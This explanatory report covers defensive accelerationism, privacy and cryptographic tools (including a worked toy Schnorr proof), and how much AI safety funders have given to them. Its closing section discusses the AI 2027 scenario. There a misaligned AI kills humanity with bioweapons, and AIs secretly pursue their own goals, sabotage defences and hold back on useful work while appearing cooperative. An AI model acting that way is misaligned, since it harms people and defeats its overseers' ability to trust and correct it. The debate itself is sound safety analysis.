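# Privacy tools, applied cryptography and open-source security as gaps in AI safety philanthropy

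## What are these technologies, and who disagrees about funding them?

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a programme for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and spread power instead of concentrating it. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in November 2023. Its supporters hold that privacy tools, modern cryptography, secure open-source software and decentralized identity make the world safer as AI grows more capable, and that AI safety funders have mostly overlooked them. The largest of these funders, whose stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI (mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control or freedom), have put most of their money elsewhere. Many people in AI safety think that was right. They argue that if dangerous systems are only a few years away, the money should go to controlling those systems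 and slowing down their makers, and that better encryption would change the outcome little.

### Using data without showing it

Privacy-enhancing technologies let people use or check data while limiting what they learn about it. Ordinary encryption protects data while it is being sent or stored, but someone has to decrypt the data to use it, and whoever runs the computer can then usually read all of it.

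A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, gives the example of a passport, which carries a digital signature from the state that issued it. The holder can use that signature to prove that she is a citizen of the country and has not already registered under another name, without revealing which citizen she is. An online vote could then limit each citizen to one ballot while keeping the ballots anonymous.

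Fully homomorphic encryption allows computing on data without decrypting it. The owner encrypts two numbers and sends them to a server that has no key. The server combines them into a third encrypted number, which the owner decrypts to get the sum or product of the originals. Since any computation can be broken down into additions and multiplications, a scheme that can do both as often as needed can in principle run any program on encrypted data. The program runs far slower than it would on unencrypted data, which is the main reason the technique is still rare. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes a small social use, in which people at a gathering in Chiang Mai used an app called Cursive to discover shared interests while keeping their data private.

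Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result while keeping their inputs secret from each other. Suppose three colleagues want to know their average salary. Ana earns 50 (in thousands). She picks two random numbers, 312 and 845, and a third, 893, that brings the sum to 2,050, which ends in 050. She keeps one of these pieces and gives one to each colleague. Ben, who earns 60, and Chloe, who earns 70, do the same with their salaries. Each person then adds up the three pieces they hold and announces the total. The sum of these totals ends in 180, so the average is 60, and each person has seen only random digits of the others' pay. Employers in Boston have used this kind of protocol to pool payroll data for a study of the city's gender pay gap.

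The protocol hides the inputs, but the answer can still reveal them. If Ben and Chloe share their salaries with each other, they can subtract both from the total of 180 to get Ana's. Differential privacy limits this leak by adding a measured amount of random noise to results, so that they reveal little about any one person. An old survey trick shows how it works. Each respondent privately tosses a coin. On heads she answers truthfully; on tails she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. If 40% of all answers are "yes", the true share is about 30%, because a quarter of all answers are "yes" by chance and half are truthful (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4). But a single "yes" proves little, because someone whose true answer is "no" still says "yes" one time in four, while someone whose true answer is "yes" says it three times in four.

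The formal definition generalizes that ratio. Changing one person's data must not change the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε, and the analyst chooses ε in advance. In the coin survey the factor is 3 and ε is about 1.1. A smaller ε means more privacy and less accurate statistics. The US Census Bureau used this principle to add noise to the tables it published from the 2020 census.

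A secure enclave uses hardware to provide privacy. It is a protected part of a processor that runs code the processor's owner cannot read or alter, and most recent smartphones contain something close to one. Buterin describes a phone's security chip as a much smaller, separate operating system that stays protected even if an attacker takes over everything else on the device. An enclave can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running, so that a remote user can check the code before sending any data. The user still has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody with physical access has broken into the chip.

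Enclaves and attestation are also the basis for hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into AI chips that report on or limit how people use the chips. Buterin sketched one in the 2025 essay. Industrial AI hardware would carry a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only with a signature every week from each of three major international bodies. The signatures would not be tied to a particular device, so there would be no practical way to authorize one data centre and switch off another.

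### A zero-knowledge proof by hand

Cryptography lets someone prove she knows a secret without revealing any of it. The Schnorr protocol is about the simplest real example, and *Schnorr Non-interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof* (Hao, 2017) gives a full specification. The protocol belongs to a family called sigma protocols, and *Interactive Sigma Proofs* (Orrù and Yun, 2026) is a draft of a common specification for them.

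All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. The cycle has eleven numbers, so 2 has order 11 and exponents work modulo 11. Alice's secret is the exponent 7. Her public key, which everyone may see, is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23. She wants to convince Bob that she knows the exponent that gives 13.

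1. Alice picks a random number, 3, and keeps it to herself. She sends Bob 2³ = 8, her commitment.
2. Bob picks a random challenge, 4, and sends it to Alice.
3. Alice computes 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, which is 9 modulo 11, and sends 9 as her response.
4. Bob computes 2⁹ = 512, which leaves 6. He also computes the commitment times the public key raised to the challenge, 8 × 13⁴. Since 13² leaves 8, 13⁴ leaves 18, and 8 × 18 = 144 leaves 6. The two sides agree, and he accepts.

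They agree because 2 raised to the power 3 + 4 × 7 is the same thing as 2³ × (2⁷)⁴, and Bob can work out the right-hand side from numbers he has already seen. (Hao has Alice subtract where she adds here. Her response would then be 8 and Bob would rearrange his check, but the proof is equally good.)

This should convince Bob because anyone who could answer two different challenges to the same commitment could also compute the secret, and so already knows it. Suppose he had sent 5 instead of 4. Alice would have answered 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11. Subtracting the two answers gives 5 − 9 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11, the secret itself. An impostor can prepare for only one challenge and hope that Bob picks it. With eleven possible challenges, she succeeds one time in eleven. Hao suggests challenges 160 bits long, which reduce her chance to one in 2¹⁶⁰. Careless users can also lose their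 keys through this subtraction. If Alice's random number generator repeats a value, anyone watching can compute her secret.

Bob has learned that Alice knows the exponent, but nothing about what it is. He could have written the whole conversation himself by choosing the challenge 4 and the response 5 first, then solving for a commitment that fits, which is 12. The check works (2⁵ leaves 9, and 12 × 18 = 216 also leaves 9), and he never used the secret. If Bob can produce convincing transcripts alone, a real transcript cannot contain anything about the secret that he lacked before. The real one convinced him only because Alice had committed to 8 before she heard the challenge. This argument assumes that Bob picks his challenges at random, as the protocol requires.

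He also has not learned who Alice is, how she got the secret, or whether she is honest about anything else, because a zero-knowledge proof covers only the statement its designer specified.

Numbers this small offer no secrecy, because Bob can search the list of eleven powers, find 13 in seventh place and learn Alice's secret. In real systems the modulus has 2,048 to 3,072 bits, or roughly 600 to 930 decimal digits, and nobody can search the list. Real systems also usually don't need Bob to take part live. The challenge is computed from Alice's commitment with a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable number, and she can publish the finished proof for anyone to check.

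Nobody has proved that recovering the exponent from the public key is hard. Cryptographers assume it is because decades of attempts have failed. Many systems run Schnorr's protocol on elliptic curves, which allow much shorter numbers, and Hao names P-256 and Curve25519 as suitable. In December 2026, the assumption that recovering the exponent is hard looks less safe than it did. At the start of the month, the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematical problems. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes the agency's reason, which is that frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some systems now in use.

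The agency did not name the systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes from the wording that 256-bit curves, including those two, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already included the larger curve and the long RSA keys that the advisory still tolerates. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that officials see no immediate threat. If Valsorda is right, an attacker could work out Alice's secret from her public key and impersonate her. Zero-knowledge proofs would still be possible, because cryptographers can build them on other assumptions, but engineers would have to replace much deployed code quickly.

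### Secure software and portable credentials

Open-source security means finding, fixing and preventing flaws in freely licensed software that many systems depend on. Online banking, for example, often relies on free libraries such as OpenSSL to encrypt the connection between browser and bank. Such libraries are hard to fund because everyone can benefit from them without paying. Buterin tried to address this by helping to develop quadratic funding, a method of matching donations that favours projects with many small donors. He reports that it tends to become a popularity contest, in which applications that people see attract money while obscure components maintained by a single volunteer get none.

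The most demanding tool in this area is formal verification, which uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification. The proof covers every input the specification allows, not just those somebody tested, but it doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out.

Decentralized identity lets people hold their own credentials and prove facts about themselves without a central operator. When someone signs in to a website through her Google account, Google learns which site she visited and could lock her out. An issuer signs a decentralized credential once, the holder keeps it on her phone, and anyone who needs to check it can verify the signature without contacting the issuer. Buterin's example from 2023 is Zupass, an application that thousands of people used for their tickets to Devconnect, an Ethereum conference. A visitor could show that she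 held a valid ticket without revealing anything else about who she was. This requires a zero-knowledge proof, so progress in decentralized identity depends partly on progress in cryptography.

### Where d/acc comes from

Buterin wrote *My techno-optimism* as a reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that called for broad enthusiasm about technology and markets. Fortune (2023) put the reply at 10,000 words. Buterin agrees with much of the manifesto, including that technology has brought enormous benefits and that even a decade of delay does great harm. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead in the right direction. He treats AI as a special case because he sees it as a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. He thinks it might kill everyone or, short of that, could give a small elite enough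 surveillance to stay in power permanently.

Buterin was equally uneasy with the accelerationists and with safety plans that rely on, in his words, "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He therefore wanted protection that does not depend on who is in charge. Buterin says the "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential. His usual example is Switzerland, where mountains made invasion hard and so, he argues, left room for a loose and very democratic state. Defensive technology is supposed to give everyone similar protection.

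"Differential" refers to differential technology development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in the early 2000s. Buterin credits the idea to the effective altruist literature. Several of the big AI safety funders also come from effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible with limited resources, so the two sides share a premise. Buterin adds the demand that protection should not give central authorities more power. He admits that sorting technologies this way is imprecise, since some serve both attack and defence and may change roles over time.

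Buterin divides defence into four areas. Two are in the physical world. Physical defence includes resilient infrastructure, such as satellite internet that keeps working in a war, and biological defence covers vaccines, air filtering and early detection of epidemics. The other two are in the digital world, and they differ in how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence deals with attacks such as breaking into a wallet, where everybody agrees, while information defence deals with things like misleading posts, where people may not. For information defence, he likes Community Notes, the system on Twitter that shows a correction only when users from different political camps approve of it.

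Nearly everything described above falls under cyber defence, so the case for d/acc as a whole differs from the case for funding cryptography. Balvi, for example, a fund that grew out of a 2021 windfall of Shiba Inu coins, has spent its money on airborne disease. But privacy tools also have uses in the other areas. In the 2025 essay, Buterin imagines thousands of people sharing readings from pocket virus detectors, which they would do only if zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy kept the data from being used for other purposes.

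The 2025 essay also addresses the objection Buterin found most compelling, which came from the AI safety community. Critics said that building defences is fine if strong AI is fifty years away, but it may be three, and then someone also has to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin largely accepted this. He supported legal liability and, if that proved too weak, the chip-based pause described above, which could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He regards both as temporary measures to give defensive technology time to mature.

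Buterin still opposes concentrated power. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he attacks a plan, defended by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which safety-minded companies race ahead of the rest, pause at the critical moment and use their lead to make one system safe. He considers this functionally the same as open jingoism, only in a gentler tone. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), his alternative combines public access to models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight.

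### The funders and their test

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest AI safety funder. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds for a handful of donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund collects donations from the public and makes mostly small grants to individuals and young organizations. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. The Future of Life Institute both campaigns and gives grants, and got most of its endowment from a cryptocurrency gift by Buterin. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, funds academic research on AI safety.

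The Foresight Institute is much smaller and is closest to d/acc. On its *Secure AI* page, it offers grants for projects that use AI to advance science and safety, on subjects including computer security, privacy and decentralized cooperation.

People in the two camps know each other. Tallinn commented on *My techno-optimism* before it came out, as did Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon.

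Many of these funders, Coefficient Giving among them, compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem more work would solve, and neglectedness is how little money and work it already gets compared with its size. Effective altruists sometimes write the test as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

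The intermediate units cancel, so the formula is true by definition, and the difficulty is in estimating the factors. The last factor is neglectedness. A gift of a million dollars increases spending by 10% in a field that spends ten million a year, and by 0.1% in a field that spends a billion. If the two fields address equally important problems and respond equally to a given percentage increase, the gift does a hundred times as much good in the smaller one. But a field can be small because nobody knows what to do with more money, in which case the tractability factor should be low and cancel the advantage.

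Funders can reach opposite conclusions about the same cryptography or software security grant, depending on how broadly they define the field. Technology companies, governments and the blockchain industry all pay for this work for their own reasons, so privacy and security as a whole are hardly neglected. But very few people work on cryptography designed specifically for catastrophic AI risk.

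## How much have AI safety funders given to them?

AI safety funders have committed about $22 million in publicly listed grants to cryptography and privacy-preserving hardware for checking AI systems. The same records contain no grant for a privacy or identity tool meant for the general public. They therefore support the d/acc complaint about tools such as encrypted messaging and digital credentials, but not a claim that the funders have ignored cryptography. The sums are still tiny beside the funders' budgets. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), that funder alone is on track to commit more than $1 billion this year to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field).

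### What a count can find

The totals include grants whose published title or purpose mentions cryptography, privacy technology, secure enclaves or privacy-preserving hardware, and whose donor aims to reduce catastrophic AI risk. The Coefficient Giving figures come from individual grant pages and a list that runs to early 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund figures come from a 2024 round about AI chips, a separate chip grant from the same year, and the full 2025 round.

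A count like this can't show that funders gave nothing, because a lot of grantmaking is never made public. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists 226 public AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving for 2025, worth about $400 million, but describes the size of Coefficient Giving's unpublished AI safety grants as unknown.

The Long-Term Future Fund's public grant records are also incomplete. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues announced in *July 2021*, a payout report for the fund, that public reports on grantees had become optional. The searchable database that followed covers only public grants, according to *EA Funds has a public grants database*. The count does not itemize this fund's grants, but this probably matters little, because they range from $5,000 to $200,000 and, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, total about $3 million a year. The count also excludes Schmidt Sciences,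 which gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025 through 27 grants.

Vague labels are a bigger problem than missing entries. The Survival and Flourishing Fund labels nearly all its grants "general support", so readers can't tell what the recipient will build. SecureDNA, for example, got $1.5 million in 2025, one of the largest sums in that round. It screens orders for synthetic DNA to catch people trying to make dangerous pathogens, and it uses cryptography so that the screener never sees the customer's order. Searching the list for "cryptography" or "privacy" wouldn't turn it up. The totals here exclude SecureDNA because its purpose is biosecurity, but there may be less obvious cases.

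The most serious gap in the list is 2026, because most of Coefficient Giving's grants from this year are too recent to be included. One eight-figure grant to a cryptography project could increase the $22 million by half.

### OpenMined

More than three quarters of the $22 million went to OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes free software for studying data and AI models without copying them or seeing them in full.

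Its first grant recommended by Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was only $28,320, for research on how privacy-enhancing technologies relate to the technical infrastructure for AI safety. The grant page has no date, but the page for the next grant mentions support in April 2022, which is probably this grant.

The next grant was about 200 times as large. Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) records it in *OpenMined* as $6,000,000 in September 2023 for AI audit software. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenMined software for AI audits*, the software should give outside researchers and auditors access to advanced AI systems while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property.

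The third grant, $10,943,400 over two years, pays for work on evaluating frontier models with secure enclaves and PySyft, OpenMined's main software library. Good Ventures gives no award date but says the grant followed the one from September 2023. The three grants total $16,971,720, and no later grant to OpenMined is known.

Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have overlooked the technology. It made a small grant, then a much larger one, then a third nearly twice the size of the second. The last grant was also large for the time. If the bulletin's figures are right, Coefficient Giving's average public AI safety grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, a sixth of what OpenMined got.

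Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. All of OpenMined's money would be 10% of the 2024 total, 5% of the 2025 total and less than 2% of what the funder expects for 2026. It is fairer to compare it with the total for all three years, about $1.5 billion, of which it would be 1.1%. Even that overstates the share, because at least $6 million of the OpenMined money dates from before 2024.

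The funder has since greatly increased its giving. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than twenty times everything it is known to have given OpenMined. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, is getting more than $70 million over two years. If OpenMined's work were among the funder's top priorities, it would probably have received a grant of similar size by now, though such a grant may exist and be unpublished.

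OpenMined also has money from outside AI safety. Sloan Foundation's *Open Collective Foundation* describes two years of core operating support for the OpenMined community, whose work includes free courses in a dozen languages and open-source tools for private research on sensitive data. This is fairly close to what d/acc supporters want, which is general privacy technology that anyone can use. AI safety funders pay OpenMined for the more specific purpose of letting outsiders test AI systems. Some of the code presumably serves both purposes, so any strict division between public tools and audit tools is somewhat artificial.

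### Zero-knowledge proofs

Grants for zero-knowledge proofs, the technique that d/acc supporters perhaps talk about most, are much smaller. Open Philanthropy lists a $615,000 grant, apparently from around February 2025, to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign for zero-knowledge proofs for secure AI audits. This is less than 4% of what OpenMined received.

Manifund, a platform where individual grantmakers give out money in public, has at least one more grant. *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols for proving properties of AI* supports a researcher who wants to prove facts about how a model was trained, such as how many arithmetic operations the training took. A country could use such a proof to show that it had kept to an agreed limit. The budget is modest, and one of Manifund's grantmakers approved it in 2026 because she wanted verification technology to be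 ready if anyone needs it. Manifund also publishes an experimental AI review of each proposal, and the main doubt in this one was whether such proofs can ever be cheap enough for the largest training runs.

Both grants are for checking AI developers. Neither would produce anything like Buterin's anonymous proof of citizenship.

### Chips that protect their owners' secrets

Most of the remaining money is for hardware. In the second half of 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran a special round for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, mechanisms that would let the parties to an agreement check each other's compliance. *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) says the donors wanted these mechanisms to preserve privacy, partly so that rules could target misuse of the most powerful chips more precisely.

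The round came to $4.1 million, slightly more than the fund had planned. Jaan Tallinn gave $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and the biotech entrepreneur Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. All of Tallinn's share went to three companies. Earendil got the most in total, about $1.3 million for two projects on security layers and standards, followed by Amodo Design with $1.2 million and TamperSec with $461,000. The Future of Life Institute gave nearly all of its share to universities, including $493,000 to the University of Southern California. Most of the institute's endowment came from Buterin's cryptocurrency gift, so some of the AI safety money counted here came indirectly from him.

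Tallinn funded one more project outside the round that year. Longterm Wiki, an online database of AI safety organizations and their funding, lists $500,000 for Saturn Data to build prototypes of the same kind of chip mechanism. This brings the hardware total to $4.6 million.

That was a serious commitment for a fund of this size. Longterm Wiki's copy of the fund's yearly totals shows $41 million for 2024 and $152 million since 2019. If the 2024 figure includes all of the chip grants, they took up 11% of it, a far larger share than Coefficient Giving has given to OpenMined over any comparable period. But they were a one-year effort and make up only 3% of the seven-year total.

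This arguably isn't privacy technology in the d/acc sense. It protects the privacy of whoever owns the chips, in practice large companies and governments. The mechanism would hide their models and data from inspectors while still letting the inspectors learn whether the owner had broken the rules. Buterin himself has proposed chip controls as a stopgap, so he has little reason to object to the hardware itself. But a d/acc supporter who asked for tools that protect citizens against powerful institutions could fairly say that this mechanism doesn't do that.

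Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* asks for similar work, including ways for chip owners to make checkable claims about their computations while keeping the details private. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, which announced the call, notes that chips already enforce some rules. For example, Nvidia slows cryptocurrency mining on certain graphics cards. Longview directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, so its awards could be significant, but they can't be included in the count without a list of winners.

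### A track called Freedom

The best place to look for privacy tools among AI safety grants is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Besides its main track, it had a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track, each with its own recommenders, who evaluate applications. Applicants could flag their projects for either one. The Freedom Track's name is a close fit for work that protects personal liberty against surveillance.

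According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the Freedom Track's recommenders also had far more money than planned, recommending $13.99 million of the $34.33 million total against a forecast of $2–4 million. Their largest recommendation, $1.56 million, was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. Another $1 million went to PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, and $749,000 to a policy centre at the RAND Corporation. All three are mainstream AI safety organizations. No recipient in the round has a name or stated purpose that refers to privacy, cryptography or digital identity.

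A grant's track label is less informative than the tracks its applicant asked for, because recommenders often crossed between tracks. Applicants that flagged only freedom received $1.11 million, about 3% of the round, while those that flagged neither freedom nor fairness received $18.91 million.

Perhaps the evaluators saw privacy projects and preferred others, or perhaps hardly any applied because people who write encryption software don't think to ask an AI safety fund for money. The fund does not publish rejected applications, so the public record doesn't show which explanation is right. Good applications would help close the gap only in the second case.

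The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute another $20–40 million in its 2026 round, with recommendations due in the autumn. The bulletin's summary of Tallinn's priorities includes data-centre certification, liability laws, off-switches and hardware-level controls, but not general privacy tools.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The largest new funder, the OpenAI Foundation, may change these totals. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 by the *AI safety funder bulletin*'s count, but its 2026 programme on "AI resilience" is already bigger than most of the field. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* reported that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants, and the bulletin estimates $250 million for the whole year.

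Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder who runs the programme, argues that aligning AI systems is only part of the problem and that society must also become harder to damage. Buterin reasons similarly about defence. The programme's four areas are resistance to engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, AI model safety, and AI's effects on young people. In cybersecurity, the foundation wants to help organizations that can't afford good defences.

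The four areas do not include privacy or identity. Some cryptography could still be funded under model safety, where Zaremba calls for public infrastructure to verify that companies are deploying models safely. If 5% of the $130 million went to privacy-preserving ways to verify this, it would add $6.5 million, almost a third of the present total. The foundation had not named the recipients when Zaremba wrote, so this is still only a possibility.

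### What the d/acc donors have given

AI safety funders have mostly stayed out of public privacy tools. Supporters of d/acc have funded these tools to some extent, but their spending is even harder to follow.

The Foresight Institute announced an AI safety grant programme of $1.5–2 million a year in November 2024. By 2025 the annual pool had roughly tripled to $4.5–5.5 million, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant* (2025). Grants ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000, and companies could apply if they explained why they needed charitable funding. The money had to cover four areas: AI security technologies, brain–computer technology, safe interaction among many AI agents, and the automation of research and forecasting. If the four areas received equal shares, which is only a guess, security would have received $1.1–1.4 million a year, and privacy tools some fraction of that.

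Foresight Institute reorganized its grant calls in 2026. Its *Grants* page lists one call for its "nodes" for AI in science and safety, and others for local computing, for coordination and accountability, and for AI-led work in biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. Local computing is probably the closest to privacy technology, since people who run an AI model on their own machines don't have to send their data to anyone else. The page doesn't give a budget for 2026.

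It doesn't identify the programme's funders either. Tallinn is one of the institute's supporters, and his 2025 round recommended $175,000 in general support. Of that, $142,000 came from the Freedom Track's recommenders, so the track did send a little money towards d/acc. But even if Foresight had spent the full $175,000 on grants, it would have covered less than 4% of that year's pool.

Buterin's own allocation is far bigger. In January 2026 he set aside 16,384 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, to spend over several years on open-source, secure and verifiable software and hardware. The tokens were then worth about $45 million. At the price EconoTimes reported on 5 December 2026, $1,333.75 after a fall of nearly 16% in a day, they would be worth about $22 million. The fund has lost less than this if Buterin sold some of the tokens at higher prices.

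There seems to be no full public account of how much he has spent. The money is also meant for finance and health as well as communication, operating systems and secure chips, so only part of it is for privacy and cryptography. Comparing the whole sum with grants that AI safety funders have already awarded would therefore overstate d/acc funding. It is better to think of the sum as a statement of intent by one very rich person whose wealth moves with the price of ether.

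### Two counts

Among grants described clearly enough to classify, AI safety funders have given nothing to privacy, cryptography and identity tools meant for the general public. Including cryptography and related technology for auditing AI raises the total to about $22.2 million. Some definitions that give totals between these two are also defensible.

| What counts | Identified grants from AI safety funders |
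|---|---|
| Privacy, cryptography and identity tools for the general public | $0 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs for checking AI developers | $615,000, plus a small Manifund grant |
| All privacy technology for auditing AI, including OpenMined | $17,586,720 |
| The same, plus privacy-preserving features in AI chips | $22,185,720 |

The biggest jump comes from OpenMined's $10.9 million grant for enclaves, which still require trust in the chip manufacturer. Someone who values cryptography because it removes the need for that trust might leave the grant out and count only software and proofs, for a total of about $6.6 million. The distinction would seem pedantic to someone who cares about whether outsiders can inspect a powerful AI system without stealing it, and they would count everything.

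Foresight is only partly an AI safety funder, since its grants also support science. Counting it as one would also raise the first row from zero to at most about a million dollars a year, based on the guess above about how it divides its money.

The sums are small whichever of these choices we make. The bulletin's figures for 2025 add up to around $550 million across all AI safety funders, with some double counting, so even the broadest total, built up over several years, equals about 4% of one year's giving. But the choice changes what kind of gap there is. The funders appear to have given nothing to public tools, so a single grant would be new for them, whereas they have supported audits since 2022 and could simply give more.

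The comparison with Buterin also depends on what is counted. He has set aside tens of millions of dollars for a purpose that includes public tools, while the AI safety funders have no recorded funding for them. On the broad count, the funders' $22.2 million is almost exactly what his tokens would sell for at the December price, and about half of what they were worth when he announced the plan.

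## Does defensive technology help against very capable AI?

The small size of these grants is a problem for AI safety only if better defences would help against the AI systems that the funders worry about. Supporters of d/acc think they would. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI can't take over the world just by being intelligent. It has to act on the world somehow, and Buterin names three ways: it could hack our computers, release a super-plague, or convince people to trust it or to distrust each other.
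2. Each route has a matching defence. Secure software and hardware make hacking harder. Clean air, early detection and vaccines do the same for plagues, as do better tools for judging information for persuasion.
3. These defences don't depend on who is attacking, or on whether "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".
4. Building them faster therefore lowers the risk even if AI developers fail to make their systems trustworthy.

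The third step separates d/acc from most AI safety research, which tries to make the most powerful systems behave as their developers intend. By contrast, an air filter removes a virus no matter who released it. Cryptography, formal verification and open-source security mostly belong to the first route. Privacy tools help a little with the second, as in Buterin's example of pocket virus detectors, and identity tools may help with the third.

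### The argument over AI 2027

Buterin applied this argument to AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Scott Alexander and others in April 2025. In one of its two endings, an American company called OpenBrain builds superhuman AI that it wrongly believes to be safe. By 2030, a system called Consensus-1 is running much of the world. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, triggers them with a chemical spray once they have infected almost everyone, and uses drones to kill the survivors.

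In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's dates for the sake of argument, although he expects superhuman AI later. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. The same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he thinks people who can cure ageing should also be able to put sensors, filters and germ-killing lamps in their buildings.

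He gives rough numbers for an airborne disease. Better air might cut transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to airway immunity 1.5-fold. Together these would cut it 18-fold, and he puts the total at 10 to 20, enough to stop even measles. That holds only near the top of his range. One measles case is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so after a tenfold cut each case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others, and the disease would keep spreading. The numbers also assume that the measures reach everybody. If each one covered a random half of possible transmissions, the combined cut would be slightly less than threefold, and each measles case would still infect four to six others.

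Buterin says that such countermeasures depend on three conditions. Local authorities, whether human or AI, must run physical security without all being controlled by Consensus-1. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and unable to control information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. The three routes of attack are connected, because an attacker who can hack the virus detectors also weakens the defence against plague. This makes computer security more valuable than the risk from hacking alone would suggest, and is probably the essay's best argument for the kind of work that AI safety funders have left to others.

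He admits that he is more optimistic about computer security than most security experts. He expects that if good AI tools for finding bugs and proving software correct are openly available, developers will eventually find all the bugs before they release their code. He thinks flaws will persist where it is hard to say what people want a program to do, and in software where security isn't critical and companies would rather add features. He argues that neither exception applies to the systems that keep us alive, but he seems to dismiss the first too quickly, since hospitals and power grids also run on software whose correct behaviour is hard to specify. One piece of his evidence, a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, comes from a survey by an AI research tool.

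Buterin wants people to protect themselves against persuasion with AI that runs on their own devices, acts in their interests and checks what they read. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person helped by an analyser that was only slightly less intelligent. Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone, is an early example. If there isn't time to equip everyone, he thinks protecting politicians, civil servants and some people inside companies might be enough.

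In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) questions who would build these defences. In the ending that Buterin criticizes, nobody has learned how to make AI loyal to anyone, so loyal analysers don't exist. Kokotajlo also thinks a world could cure cancer and still be unable to defend itself. In his scenario, OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent have absorbed or crushed their competitors by then, and their AIs produce nearly all the new technology. Those AIs secretly pursue their own goals and would sabotage any defence that threatened those goals.

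Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might advance, answered in the comments that sabotage could expose the AI. OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts listed a great idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the staff could train it not to.

Kokotajlo replied by comparing the AI to OpenAI. Many people would like OpenAI to limit its own power, and outside experts could list the ten best reforms. OpenAI might well be pursuing none of them, yet this wouldn't convince the public that the company was evil. An AI could likewise run showy defence projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, objected that a company's whole staff has much more leverage over its AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI.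 Kokotajlo agreed that the case would be different if everyone at OpenBrain wanted defences and distrusted the AI, but he expects the leadership to trust it.

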